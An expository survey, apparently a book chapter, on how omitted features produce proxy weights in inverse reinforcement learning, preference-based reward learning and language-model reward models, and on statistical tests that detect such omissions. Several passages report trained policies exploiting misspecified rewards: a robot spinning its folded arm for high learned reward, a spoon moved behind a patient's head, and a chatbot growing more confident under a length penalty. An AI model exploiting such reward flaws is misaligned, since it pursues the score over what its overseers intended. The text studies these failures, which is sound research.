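Experimenters who tell people what to care about know which feature the learner lacks and can see which other features take on its weight. Bobu and colleagues did this with the robot arm in the kitchen example. Twelve people each guided the arm past a laptop while it carried a cup of coffee to the table. The reward was linear in the robot's three features (efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop). In two of the four conditions, the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for that distance, so these two conditions are true cases of omission.

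### The confidence parameter

Engineers usually fix β, the softmax model's measure of consistency, in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights. They give every weight vector a length of 1, so that β alone sets the scale. They consider 19 weight vectors, which mix the three features in different proportions, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Every combination starts equally likely, and they update the probabilities after each demonstration, as in Bayesian IRL.

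When β is near 0, the model predicts random choices whatever the weights are. When β is large, it predicts that the person will take almost exactly the best path. If some weight vector makes the demonstrated path nearly the best available, that vector fits well with a high β. If no vector does, the path is very improbable under a high β, and the posterior probability shifts to the lowest values of β. The fitted weights of maximum entropy IRL correspond to β times the weight vector, so a low β strongly attenuates them.

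Two details of the set-up affect how much proxy weight could appear. No weight could be negative, so a missing preference could make the robot avoid the laptop but never seek it out. Bobu and colleagues generated the 1,500 available paths by optimising random mixtures of the three listed features, so probably few of the paths differ mainly in their distance from the person. They acknowledge that this sampling method has no theoretical justification but say it works well in practice.

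### What the robot inferred from the demonstrations

The researchers first checked the method on a listed feature. In 10 of the 12 demonstrations, participants kept the cup away from the laptop, and these demonstrations produced a high β and put the most weight on the laptop feature. The other two paths came too close to the laptop, so pooling all 12 lowered the most probable β to about 1, from about 100 for a good single demonstration.

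Participants then kept the cup away from their bodies. From one position, the probability spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors, at the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the probability to the lowest β. This was the right conclusion because the demonstrations contained no evidence about the laptop, the table or efficiency.

In the next condition, the researchers moved the person but kept the start and end of the arm's path the same. Some participants chose paths that avoided both their bodies and the laptop, although nobody had asked them to avoid the laptop. A single demonstration of this kind produced a high β for the vector that puts all the weight on the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and their demonstrations produced a low β. With all 12 pooled, confidence stayed low, but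 the laptop vector had a slightly higher β than the other vectors.

The pooled result resembles the formula for a proxy weight with attenuation. Avoiding the laptop partly coincided with avoiding the body, which makes δu positive. The paths that ignored the laptop look like noise, which shrinks the proxy weight.

Bobu and colleagues consider the laptop inference reasonable because the robot can still do its task using another feature. This holds only while the person stays in the same place, and moving her had been enough to change the result from no inference about the laptop to a confident one.

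A low β can also occur when the feature list is complete. In the fourth condition, participants kept the cup close to the table, which was a listed feature. This feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal path drops to the table at once and then slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the weight, but all 12 together identified the right one. Bobu and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

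### Pushing the robot while it works

People can also teach a robot by pushing it during a task. The robot compares the path resulting from the push with its planned path and changes each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature's count. If a push brings the arm closer to the table, the robot increases its penalty on distance from the table.

This rule attributes every push to the listed features. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, but the reward was again linear and its only feature was distance from the table. The pushes also changed the arm's height, so the robot learned a weight on table distance that the person never meant to teach, and its path oscillated.

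To limit this unintended learning, Bobu and colleagues estimate β by comparing the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. For example, pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so someone who pushes mostly sideways probably wants something else, even if the cup also ends up lower. The more effort the person spent beyond the minimum, the lower the estimate of β, and the less the robot changes its weights.

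The researchers first tested this on recorded pushes from another 12 people, who each pushed the arm once to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the cup's angle. The estimate of β was higher when the robot's list included the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). But even pushes that the list could not explain noticeably changed the listed features, so a robot that learned from every push would have assigned some weight wrongly.

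They then ran a user study with 12 participants and four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high above the table in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. It had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Participants did every task with both the ordinary update rule and the rule that uses β, without knowing how either worked. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so the true objective was known. Regret here meant the difference in feature counts between the ideal path and the actual one, rather than lost reward as in the courier example.

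The rule that uses β had lower regret overall (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058), and its advantage depended on whether the feature was missing (F(1,187) = 6.77, p = 0.0101). The advantage was significant when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the two rules did not differ detectably when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding them. This makes sense because the rule only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing and cannot teach it about the angle of a cup when it has no feature for angle. The study was small, and ten of the participants had a technical background.

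An evaluation without a known objective can easily miss proxy weight. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers players' rewards from their moves in competitive games. In another case of omission proper, one of its simulations leaves one of five true features out of a linear reward. As the data grow, the fitted weights approach the four weights that best reproduce the players' true values, and the predicted behaviour approaches the players' real behaviour. Those four target weights already include the proxy weight, so the simulation supports the projection formula but doesn't show how far the fitted weights are from the players' own.

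### Learning from comparisons

Many recent systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two trajectories and says which is better, and the learner fits a softmax model in which those two are the only options. If the reward is linear, the formulas for proxy weight still apply.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how such learning goes wrong. It used a neural network for the reward, so there are no individual feature weights to inspect. Tien, He and colleagues generated the comparisons from a known true reward, trained the network on up to 52,326 of them, and then trained a simulated robot on the learned reward. In the main experiment, the network's inputs included everything the true reward depends on, along with irrelevant quantities such as joint angles.

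| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse robot a higher score than the better one, so the failure came from the reward rather than the robot's training.

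In the reaching task, a small misplaced weight on speed did a lot of damage. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. In the training data, faster arms had slightly higher rewards, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. A robot that folds its arm and spins moves far faster than most arms in the data, and the learned reward gave it 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the successful robot. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

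In these experiments the true features were present, but the preference data were ambiguous. In a simpler simulation, a running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the largest set of comparisons was enough for the learned reward to rank a good policy above a poor one. More data did not fix the learned rewards in the three main tasks, although irrelevant inputs did not cause all of the poor results. In the feeding task, the network rewarded a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two are equal, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

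Tien and colleagues also tested a feature that was actually missing by hiding the food from the reward network. The network still received the distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a robot trained on a reward that included the food. The success rate with the food included was 60.3% in the main experiment, so part of this gap depends on the set-up. The network put extra weight on one component of the distance to the mouth, which affects the true reward, and on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which do not. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

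The two kinds of failure also differed when the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance called EPIC that is 0 for equivalent rewards. With noisy preferences, the worse reward had a smaller distance on the training trajectories (0.136, compared with 0.165) and a larger one only where the trained robot went. With the food hidden, the distance was already 0.684 on the training trajectories. Engineers cannot use EPIC as a test because they don't have the true reward.

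A network can also fail to use information that its inputs contain. The itch task requires touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous contact and not pressing too hard. The network had all the relevant measurements but never learned to combine them, even with more data and a larger network. Adding one input that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratch greatly improved performance. The raw measurements would help a linear reward even less, since a weighted sum cannot represent a condition with all three requirements.

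Penalising the robot for leaving the training data did not help either. The policy learned to exploit the penalty term too, and performance fell. A similar penalty worked in the traffic and pandemic simulations described earlier, so whether it helps seems to depend on the details.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* studies ambiguity in six small grid worlds. In three, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water predicts success in trajectories that go straight to the goal. In the other three, features such as the goal's position or the key's colour are misleading in 90% of the training levels, and the test levels break the pattern. The reward model is a neural network that also tracks uncertainty about its own parameters, and it always receives the true goal as input.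 To imitate settings where failures have serious consequences, the researchers limited poor trajectories to 10% of the data, which leaves few examples of still water away from the goal.

On a task that involves crossing a strip of lava, ordinary preference learning with 300 comparisons averaged a return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. The researchers attribute this spread to how often runs learn the wrong goal. In a separate set of 25 runs, six failed. The researchers' own method, which selects informative trajectories and ranks them, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0 using 300 comparisons. Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to bring its spread down to that level, and some runs still failed with 900.

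Ambiguity should produce different inferred goals across runs. But if a feature is missing and data are plentiful, repeated fits of a linear reward would normally give the same wrong weights. Consistent results across runs are therefore no evidence that the feature list is complete.

### Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers use comparisons on a much larger scale. People or other models choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns from these choices to score answers. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is usually a language model that converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, followed by a linear layer that converts the list into a score. The reward is therefore linear, but in features that nobody chose or named. The distinction between omission and ambiguity is also less sharp.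 The reward model receives the whole answer, so in principle it could take correctness into account. But if the list of numbers does not encode correctness, the linear layer cannot use it, and the effect is the same as omission.

Several of the proxies are simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures an answer's length in characters and counts its paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Researchers focused mostly on length at first, because early reward models often scored long answers highly regardless of how helpful they were.

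The preference for length has since reversed in several newer models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model from 2023 chose the concise correct answer over the incorrect one about as often as chance, but chose the wordy correct answer over the incorrect one far more often. This model apparently could not tell right from wrong on these problems, so correctness was in effect a missing feature and length served as its proxy.

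Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were instead more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy. All five models had a statistically significant length bias in one direction or the other. The weight on laptop distance changed sign similarly in the kitchen example.

Confidence is another proxy. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Confident answers are probably right more often than hesitant ones in the training data, and a model that cannot check the answer has to rely on tone.

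*PIKA* (2025) concludes that length is not the dominant factor in which answers are preferred. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, the preferred answer was only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest answer won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The conclusion seems fair, but the figures don't show whether longer answers scored higher because of their length or because they were better. Even a modest weight on length can still matter once a chatbot is trained to maximise the score.

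Researchers can avoid that difficulty by planting an irrelevant feature, because they know its true weight is zero. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. If the additions were independent, only the preferred answer has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 4%. The maximum-likelihood weight on the phrase is then ln(0.64/0.04) ≈ 2.8. In a reward model that is right about 70% of the time, the rewards of two typical answers differ by only about 0.9, so the phrase should decide most pairs in which just one answer has it.

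The results fit this estimate. At test time, Yang and colleagues added the phrase to preferred and rejected answers alike, with a probability of 30%. If they did so independently, 42% of pairs had it in only one answer. If the standard reward model always followed the phrase in those pairs, its accuracy would drop from the usual 70.6% to about 62%. It dropped to 59.2%, so the model probably also learned less about everything else. Their own model dropped only from 72.3% to 70.6%. It splits the list of numbers into two parts, lets the linear layer use only one of them, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the preference.

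The planted phrase gets weight because the researchers added it after the choices were made. It therefore carries information about the choices themselves, including the part that no feature of the original answers can predict. In this respect it behaves like a proxy for an omitted feature, although this is not a simple case of omission. It is not a case of ambiguity either, because the data distinguish the phrase from quality.

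Wu and Choudhury (2025) give a clearer example of ambiguity in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their reward model, also a linear layer on a language model, learned to pick the odd one out of five foods. In each training set, four foods came from one category, such as fruit, and one came from another. "Odd one out" and "not a fruit" therefore gave the same answer on every training example. When the four matching foods came from a different category, the model often did no better than chance (20%), probably because it had learned "not a fruit". Adding unlabelled examples from the new category to the training corrected most of this. Wu and Choudhury warn that even this training could fail if the new task swapped the roles of fruit and vegetables.

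### Removing one proxy can strengthen another

Reward models usually have several correlated proxies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's reliance on named features, such as length and confidence, by regressing its scores on them over a chosen set of answers. This applies the projection formula to a finished reward model, and the result again depends on which answers are in the set.

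They then trained a small language model on a current reward model while subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on a test of open-ended factual questions but did not change on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the change. The model could no longer gain much from length, but it could earn a high score by expressing more confidence.

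Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting a feature's estimated contribution from a reward does not change the other coefficients on the original set of answers. The shift towards confidence appears only when a chatbot trains on the altered reward and starts producing different answers. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it or overcorrecting.

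Newer benchmarks focus on cases where a proxy fails. For example, *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set, drawn from 140,000 human preferences, of pairs in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer. Such a test exposes a weight on length or formatting much better than average accuracy does. But Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

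## Testing fitted weights for a missing feature

Experimenters who plant a proxy know the true reward, but an engineer who has only a fitted reward and its demonstrations must look for traces of a missing feature, starting with the easiest checks. The courier is a useful test case for each check because she cares only about quiet. Her learned park weight of 1.42 is therefore entirely proxy weight, and a good check should cast doubt on it.

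### Signs and sizes

The engineer should first rule out ambiguity in the weights, using EconIRL's condition that no column of feature differences is a linear combination of the others. If one column is nearly such a combination, the weights involved have large standard errors, and a strange value is weak evidence of a missing feature. A strange value with a small standard error needs another explanation.

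The next step is to compare each weight's sign with what is known about the demonstrator. The e-bike riders' weight of +0.64 on length fails this check, because few people rent a bicycle to take a longer route. Sizes are harder to judge because the scale of the weights is arbitrary, but the ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature the demonstrator would trade for the other. If a fit gives −0.4 per mile and −0.1 per minute, it implies that the driver would accept four extra minutes to save one mile, which would be odd for someone paid by the delivery. A large weight on a feature that barely varied in the demonstrations is also suspicious, since the slope δ tends to be large for such features.

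This check takes very little effort, but it catches only errors big enough to look absurd. The courier's park weight passes because many cyclists like parks. An engineer using the check may also dismiss a real but unusual preference as an artefact.

### Refitting by environment

If the feature list is complete and the model of the person is right, the weights should be the same wherever she gives demonstrations. If a feature is missing, the learned weight is roughly w + δu, which changes with δ. The engineer can therefore split the demonstrations by district, season or kitchen layout, fit each part separately and compare the weights.

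Suppose the courier works in two districts. The park is the quieter route for 90% of choices in the first district and 70% in the second, and the learned park weights are 1.42 and 0.63. With 400 choices in each district, the standard errors are 0.126 and 0.105, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.126² + 0.105²) ≈ 0.164. The difference of 0.79 is about 4.8 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

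The check works only if δ differs a lot between the districts. If the second district's figure were 85% instead of 70%, the weights would be 1.42 and 1.19, only 1.3 standard errors apart. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 1,800 choices in each district. If the park were quieter 90% of the time in both districts, the weights would agree, and both would be wrong. Stable weights are therefore reassuring only if the districts differ in ways that would have changed the correlation. The engineer should also split the data by something settled before the choice, such as the district or the date. Splitting by the route she took would select trips by their outcome, which would itself make the weights differ.

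Drift has other causes too:

- Different people may have given the demonstrations in each place.
- Attenuation may be stronger in one place, because the person chooses less consistently there (she may be tired, or the controls awkward) or because an unrelated omitted feature varies more. The courier's weight of −0.45 per kilometre, for example, would be −1 in a district where noise never differed between routes.
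- The preference for a listed feature may be curved, so that a straight-line fit depends on the range of values in the data.
- The model of the person may be wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* analyses demonstrators who have false beliefs about what their actions lead to, or who discount the future more than the model assumes. Such errors can distort the weights by different amounts in different environments.

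With several listed features, the engineer can separate some of these causes by comparing the ratios between their weights. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the cause is probably attenuation. If one weight falls while the others stay the same, a changed correlation is more likely. Unless the same person worked in every district, differences between people could also explain the change.

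Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, study the effect of a treatment on an outcome when an unrecorded cause may influence both and the true effect may differ between environments. They note that a single dataset generally can't rule out such a cause, and that comparing estimates across environments detects one only if the true effect is the same everywhere.

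Karlsson and Krijthe's alternative compares individuals within an environment, such as a hospital. Suppose one hospital's patients are sicker in a way its records don't show, so its doctors treat more of them and more do badly. One patient's treatment then helps predict another patient's outcome, even after accounting for the second patient's own treatment and both patients' recorded characteristics. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that this dependence appears exactly when there is a hidden common cause, provided the process behind each variable varies from hospital to hospital independently of the others. In simulations and in tests based partly on real data about twins, their procedure was usually right, particularly when the bias was large.

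For a fitted reward, the difference in a listed feature corresponds to the treatment and the choice to the outcome. In a log from many districts, a district's typical detour size should not help predict an individual choice once the lengths of the routes in that choice are known. The test assumes that any variation in preferences among districts is independent of the street layout, so it could go wrong if people who love quiet tend to settle in districts where the quiet routes are short.

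### The same situation, different actions

Data from a single environment can also reveal a missing feature. In the blood-pressure example from Benac and colleagues, patients with identical records receive different treatments, and no reward that depends only on the record can explain both treatments as the best choice.

A softmax demonstrator also varies her choices, so the engineer should look for a pattern in the variation. Suppose the courier's 400 trips are 200 days with one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the quieter route stays the same all day. If she simply had a taste for parks and chose the park 80.5% of the time, her two choices would be independent, and they would match on

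0.805² + 0.195² ≈ 68.6%

of days. In fact she responds to noise, and both choices respond to the same noise, so they match on 0.881² + 0.119² ≈ 79.0% of days. The gap is about three standard errors. Nothing in the engineer's data records noise, but the agreement between trips shows that something persists through the day. It might also be habit, if she tends to repeat the morning's route in the afternoon.

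Benac and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They ask for the smallest change to the recorded situation that would make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary IRL reward to the recorded data, then freeze it.
2. Place a number of reference points among the recorded situations.
3. Give each trajectory its own adjustments, one for every combination of reference point and action. An adjustment raises or lowers the reward of that action in situations near the point, and its influence fades with distance.
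4. Tune the adjustments to make the recorded actions likely, with a penalty on their total size.
5. Average that total size over the trajectories.

Freezing the reward in step 1 limits the adjustments to what the recorded data could not explain. The adjustments enter the reward as a plain sum, because otherwise the method could make them arbitrarily small and compensate with a large coefficient. The penalty applies once per trajectory instead of once per decision, so a hidden fact that affects many decisions is penalised only once. Further penalties keep the fitted behaviour consistent with its reward and make it match the result of step 1 when the adjustments are zero.

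The number of hidden variables is known in the navigation tasks. In the first task, one hidden yes-or-no variable determined whether the expert turned left or right at a central square. Two more tasks each had two such turns, controlled by one hidden variable in the second task and by two independent ones in the third. The average adjustment sizes were 1.2, 1.1 and 2.7 respectively, so they increased with the number of hidden variables, not the number of turns.

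As the researchers hid more of the expert's information in the cancer simulator, the size of the adjustments rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65. The largest adjustments fell in the months that ordinary IRL predicted badly. When the learner's only input was the month, these were around months 3, 9 and 22.

The third test used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave a drug that raises blood pressure, a dose of fluid, both, or neither.

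| What the learner could use | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average adjustment size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

The adjustments barely changed in size when the learner gained measurements that had little to do with the decisions, but they shrank by more than half when it gained the useful ones. The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence, because the method tunes each trajectory's adjustments to that trajectory's own actions. Benac and colleagues add that the method may become hard to fit when each situation has many measurements, because the reference points then cover the space thinly.

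The remaining 5.63 could reflect unrecorded bedside observations, differences between doctors, or mistakes. The method assumes that the expert acts nearly optimally, so it attributes all unexplained behaviour to missing information. In the courier example, it would attribute both the sports days and her random trips along the noisier route to hidden information.

The frozen reward also keeps its proxy weight. For the courier, step 1 would learn the weight of 1.42, and the adjustments would measure only what that weight fails to explain, which is the remainder u·e and leaves out δu. Small adjustments therefore mean that the listed features reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour well on these data, but her true weights may still be quite different from the fitted ones.

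### An outside variable

An engineer who suspects that a particular feature is missing often has a related variable, even if the feature was never measured. Economists have a formal test of this kind for purchases, where the weight on price can be a proxy for qualities that the dataset lacks. Kim and Petrin's *Tests for Price Endogeneity in Differentiated Product Models* (2013) builds a stand-in for the missing quality from the price.

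To test a choice model for a missing feature, researchers can predict each product's price from all the recorded data, including cost factors that buyers do not care about, and subtract the prediction from the actual price. A product priced above its prediction may have a quality missing from the data. The researchers then add this difference to the choice model as an extra feature and test whether its weight is zero, as it should be if no relevant quality is missing.

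The simulations had 200 markets with 20 buyers each, with 500 runs per case. In one case, the correlation between price and the omitted quality was 0.55, and the ordinary model estimated price sensitivity at 0.51 when the true value was 1. The test detected the problem in all 500 runs at the 1% significance level, and the estimate averaged 0.99 once the extra feature was included. In another case the correlation was only 0.15, and the test still detected the problem in over 99% of runs. In real data on cable and satellite television, the test also indicated that price was a proxy for something else.

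The test works only if the extra feature is not a combination of the listed ones. The cost influence meets this condition. Margarine's wholesale price, for example, affects the shop's price, but shoppers don't care about it. A rejection doesn't prove that price is the affected feature, because the missing feature may be correlated with another listed feature instead.

Comparing the fitted model's predicted total with the actual total for a variable outside the feature list can reveal a missing feature without refitting. The listed features can't be used for this test because the moment condition makes the model's total error on each of them exactly zero.

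Suppose the school holds its sports days every second Friday, and the courier rides from Monday to Friday. The engineer doesn't know about the sports days but breaks down the model's errors by weekday. Of 400 trips, 80 are on Fridays. The model predicts that the courier takes the park route on about 64 of those, but she took it on about 40. Fitting the park weight separately gives 0 for Fridays and 2 for other days, a difference of about seven standard errors. The engineer has to let the park weight vary by weekday, because a plain "Friday" feature has the same value for both routes and cancels out.

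If the fitted weight on parks vanishes on Fridays, the model is probably missing a feature, since a taste for parks is unlikely to disappear one day a week. The test doesn't identify the missing feature, because crowds or a weekly market would give the same result. A fit can also pass the test and still lack a feature unrelated to the day of the week, such as the smoothness of the road. The test's usefulness therefore depends on how well the engineer guesses which outside variable to use.

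### How strong would the missing feature have to be?

When the other checks find nothing, the engineer can ask how strong an omitted feature would have to be to produce the whole fitted weight, then judge whether such a feature is plausible. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

Economists have long relied on an informal test for omitted variables. They add control variables to a regression, and if the coefficient they care about hardly moves, they conclude that omitted variables are unlikely to matter. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that this argument must also consider how much the controls improve the fit, measured by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression explains. Her example is a regression of wages on education in which ability has two components. If the researcher can measure only the minor component,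 adding it barely changes the coefficient on education because it explains little of the variation in wages, and the bias from the major component remains.

In its simplest form, her adjusted coefficient is

b₂ − (b₁ − b₂)·(R²max − R²₂)/(R²₂ − R²₁)

where b₁ and R²₁ come from the regression without controls, b₂ and R²₂ from the one with controls, and R²max is the R² that a complete list of variables would reach. The formula assumes that the missing variables are related to the feature of interest just as strongly as the controls are. To apply it to a reward, suppose the weight on laptop distance falls from 1.0 to 0.9 when the engineer adds more features, and a complete list would explain half the variation in reward differences. If the added features raised R² from 0.10 to 0.40, the adjusted weight is 0.87. If they raised it only from 0.10 to 0.12, the adjusted weight is −1.0. The weight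 moved by the same amount both times, but in the second case the formula reverses its sign. In the e-bike study, seven features from street photographs moved the weight on length only from −0.46 to −0.48, which is reassuring only if those features also improved the predictions noticeably.

Oster suggests setting R²max at 1.3 times the R² of the regression with controls. At that value, at least 90% of a sample of results from randomised experiments survive, compared with about 45% of the non-randomised results in her sample of well-cited papers. Researchers also report a ratio that measures how strongly the missing variables would have to be related to the feature of interest, relative to the controls, to bring that feature's coefficient to zero. They commonly treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of robustness.

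Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found a problem with that practice. It can take a much smaller ratio to flip a coefficient's sign than to bring it to zero, because the adjusted coefficient can jump past zero. In a study of social clubs and the rise of the Nazi party, a zero effect fitted the data only when the ratio reached −32, but a ratio of 0.586 was enough for a negative effect. They prove that, unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be, the ratio needed to flip the sign never exceeds 1, so no result is robust to a change of sign by the usual standard. The sign matters for rewards because it determines whether a robot avoids the laptop or seeks it out.

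Oster's methods are for linear models, so an engineer can apply them to recovered reward differences but not directly to the weights of a softmax fit, which also change as added features reduce attenuation. The assumption that missing features resemble the listed ones also seems doubtful for rewards, because designers list whatever is easy to measure and the missing features are likely to be different.

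Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, avoid that assumption. They start from the ordinary formula, which they describe as the omitted variable's impact multiplied by its imbalance, the same product as u and δ. They then express both factors as shares of variation, so that the units of the missing variable don't matter. Their robustness value is the share that a missing variable would have to explain, both of the feature of interest and of the outcome, after accounting for the other listed variables, to bring the coefficient to zero:

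RV = ½(√(k⁴ + 4k²) − k²)

where k is the coefficient's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of data points minus the number of fitted coefficients).

The paper's example is a survey in Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace. The coefficient's t-value was 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of 13.9%. In the paper's calculation, a missing variable as influential as gender would explain about 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injuries. Both are below 13.9%, so such a variable could not account for the result. Gender is a useful comparison because it plausibly affected who suffered violence more than any other personal trait.

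Cinelli and Hazlett also criticise Oster's ratio. The ratio is supposed to compare how strongly missing and listed variables are related to the feature of interest, but it also depends on how they are related to the outcome. A missing variable with half as much influence as a listed one on both the feature and the outcome can still have a ratio of 1.

If the courier's true park weight is zero, the linear formula gives δu = 1.42. Suppose the engineer suspects that the missing feature is quiet and guesses that the park is quieter nine times in ten, so that δ = 0.8. Then u is about 1.8, which is below the true value of 2 because the formula ignores attenuation. The exact calculation, which works backwards from her 80.5% share of park trips, is not much harder.

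| Slope δ of quiet on park | Preference u needed, linear formula | Preference u needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.02 | 2.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.36 | impossible |

If the slope is below about 0.61, no preference for quiet, however strong, can produce the whole weight. The linear formula misses this limit. The engineer must then decide whether the park could be quieter on at least four days in five, and whether the courier could care enough about quiet to pick the quieter of two otherwise equal routes 88% of the time. Both are easy to believe, so the fitted weight is weak evidence that the courier likes parks.

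The robustness value can also be computed for the courier by listing each day's two routes in random order and regressing her choice (+1 for the first route, −1 for the second) on which of them is the park, coded the same way. It is 53%, nearly four times that of the Darfur result. Yet the missing feature, quiet, accounts for the entire coefficient. It explains 64% of the variation in the park variable and 33% of the variation in her choices that the park variable leaves unexplained. Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for a safe robustness value. Whether a value is reassuring depends on which missing features are plausible, and quiet is plausible here because routes through parks are often quiet. The value doesn't depend on the number of trips, so with 10,000 trips it would still be 53%, although the t-value would be five times as large.

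### When no test can work

Suppose the park is the quieter route on every day and in every district in the data. As in the kitchen example, a courier who cares only about quiet and one who cares only about parks, and just as strongly, make every choice with the same probability, so they are equally likely to produce any given dataset. Any test will therefore flag both couriers equally often. If it rarely raises a false alarm for the first, it will also rarely detect the missing park feature for the second.

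Each check fails here. The weights agree across districts, and her morning and afternoon choices match exactly as often as independent choices would. Minimum-perturbation IRL finds only her ordinary randomness, and no outside variable improves the predictions. The sensitivity analysis shows that a preference of 2 for quiet would explain everything, but the engineer cannot confirm or refute that preference. The inferred consistency β also stays high, as it did when participants' demonstrations happened to avoid the laptop.

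The same is true whenever one fixed combination of the differences in the listed features gives the differences in the omitted feature in every situation. Of the five checks, only the comparison with what is known about the demonstrator can help in this case, because it uses information from outside the demonstrations.

A missing feature that rarely appears in the log is almost as hard to detect as one that never appears. If sports days fell on 1% of trips, a log of 400 trips would contain about four. She would nearly always take the street on those days, but she also takes it on about 47 ordinary days. An engineer with the school's calendar could pick out the four trips and notice the pattern. Without the calendar, those trips would look like four more lapses.

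## Collecting better demonstrations and correcting the weights

If the engineer suspects that the courier's park weight of 1.42 reflects a preference for quiet, the next step depends on what the weight is for. Describing the courier's tastes requires her true park weight, which is zero. A navigation app needs a reward that picks routes she would like, and the proxy weight does this well wherever the park is usually the quieter route. A remedy that makes the park weight more accurate can therefore make the app's routes worse.

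### Demonstrations that separate the features

One remedy is to collect demonstrations in situations where the proxy and the suspected feature no longer go together. In the kitchen, the person could stand at the sink for half of the demonstrations. The courier could make extra trips on sports days. If the park was the quieter route on 360 of her first 400 trips, another 320 trips on sports days would make each route quieter half the time, and the learned park weight would fall to zero.

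Separating the features is harder when a person teaches by moving a robot's arm, because moving the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from whatever is next to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues tested a method that lets a person move objects while the robot replays the same motion. The robot had to learn to avoid a laptop but could ignore a cup beside it. In some runs, the researchers taught it by moving the arm away from the laptop. In others, they kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop away. They then tested the robot with the laptop in a new place.

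After the arm movements, all four models put the cost near where the laptop and cup had originally stood instead of tying it to the laptop. This proxy works until somebody moves the laptop. After the scene edits, one model learned a cost close to the true one, two spread the cost over too wide an area, and the fourth, an earlier method called FERL, did not connect it with the laptop.

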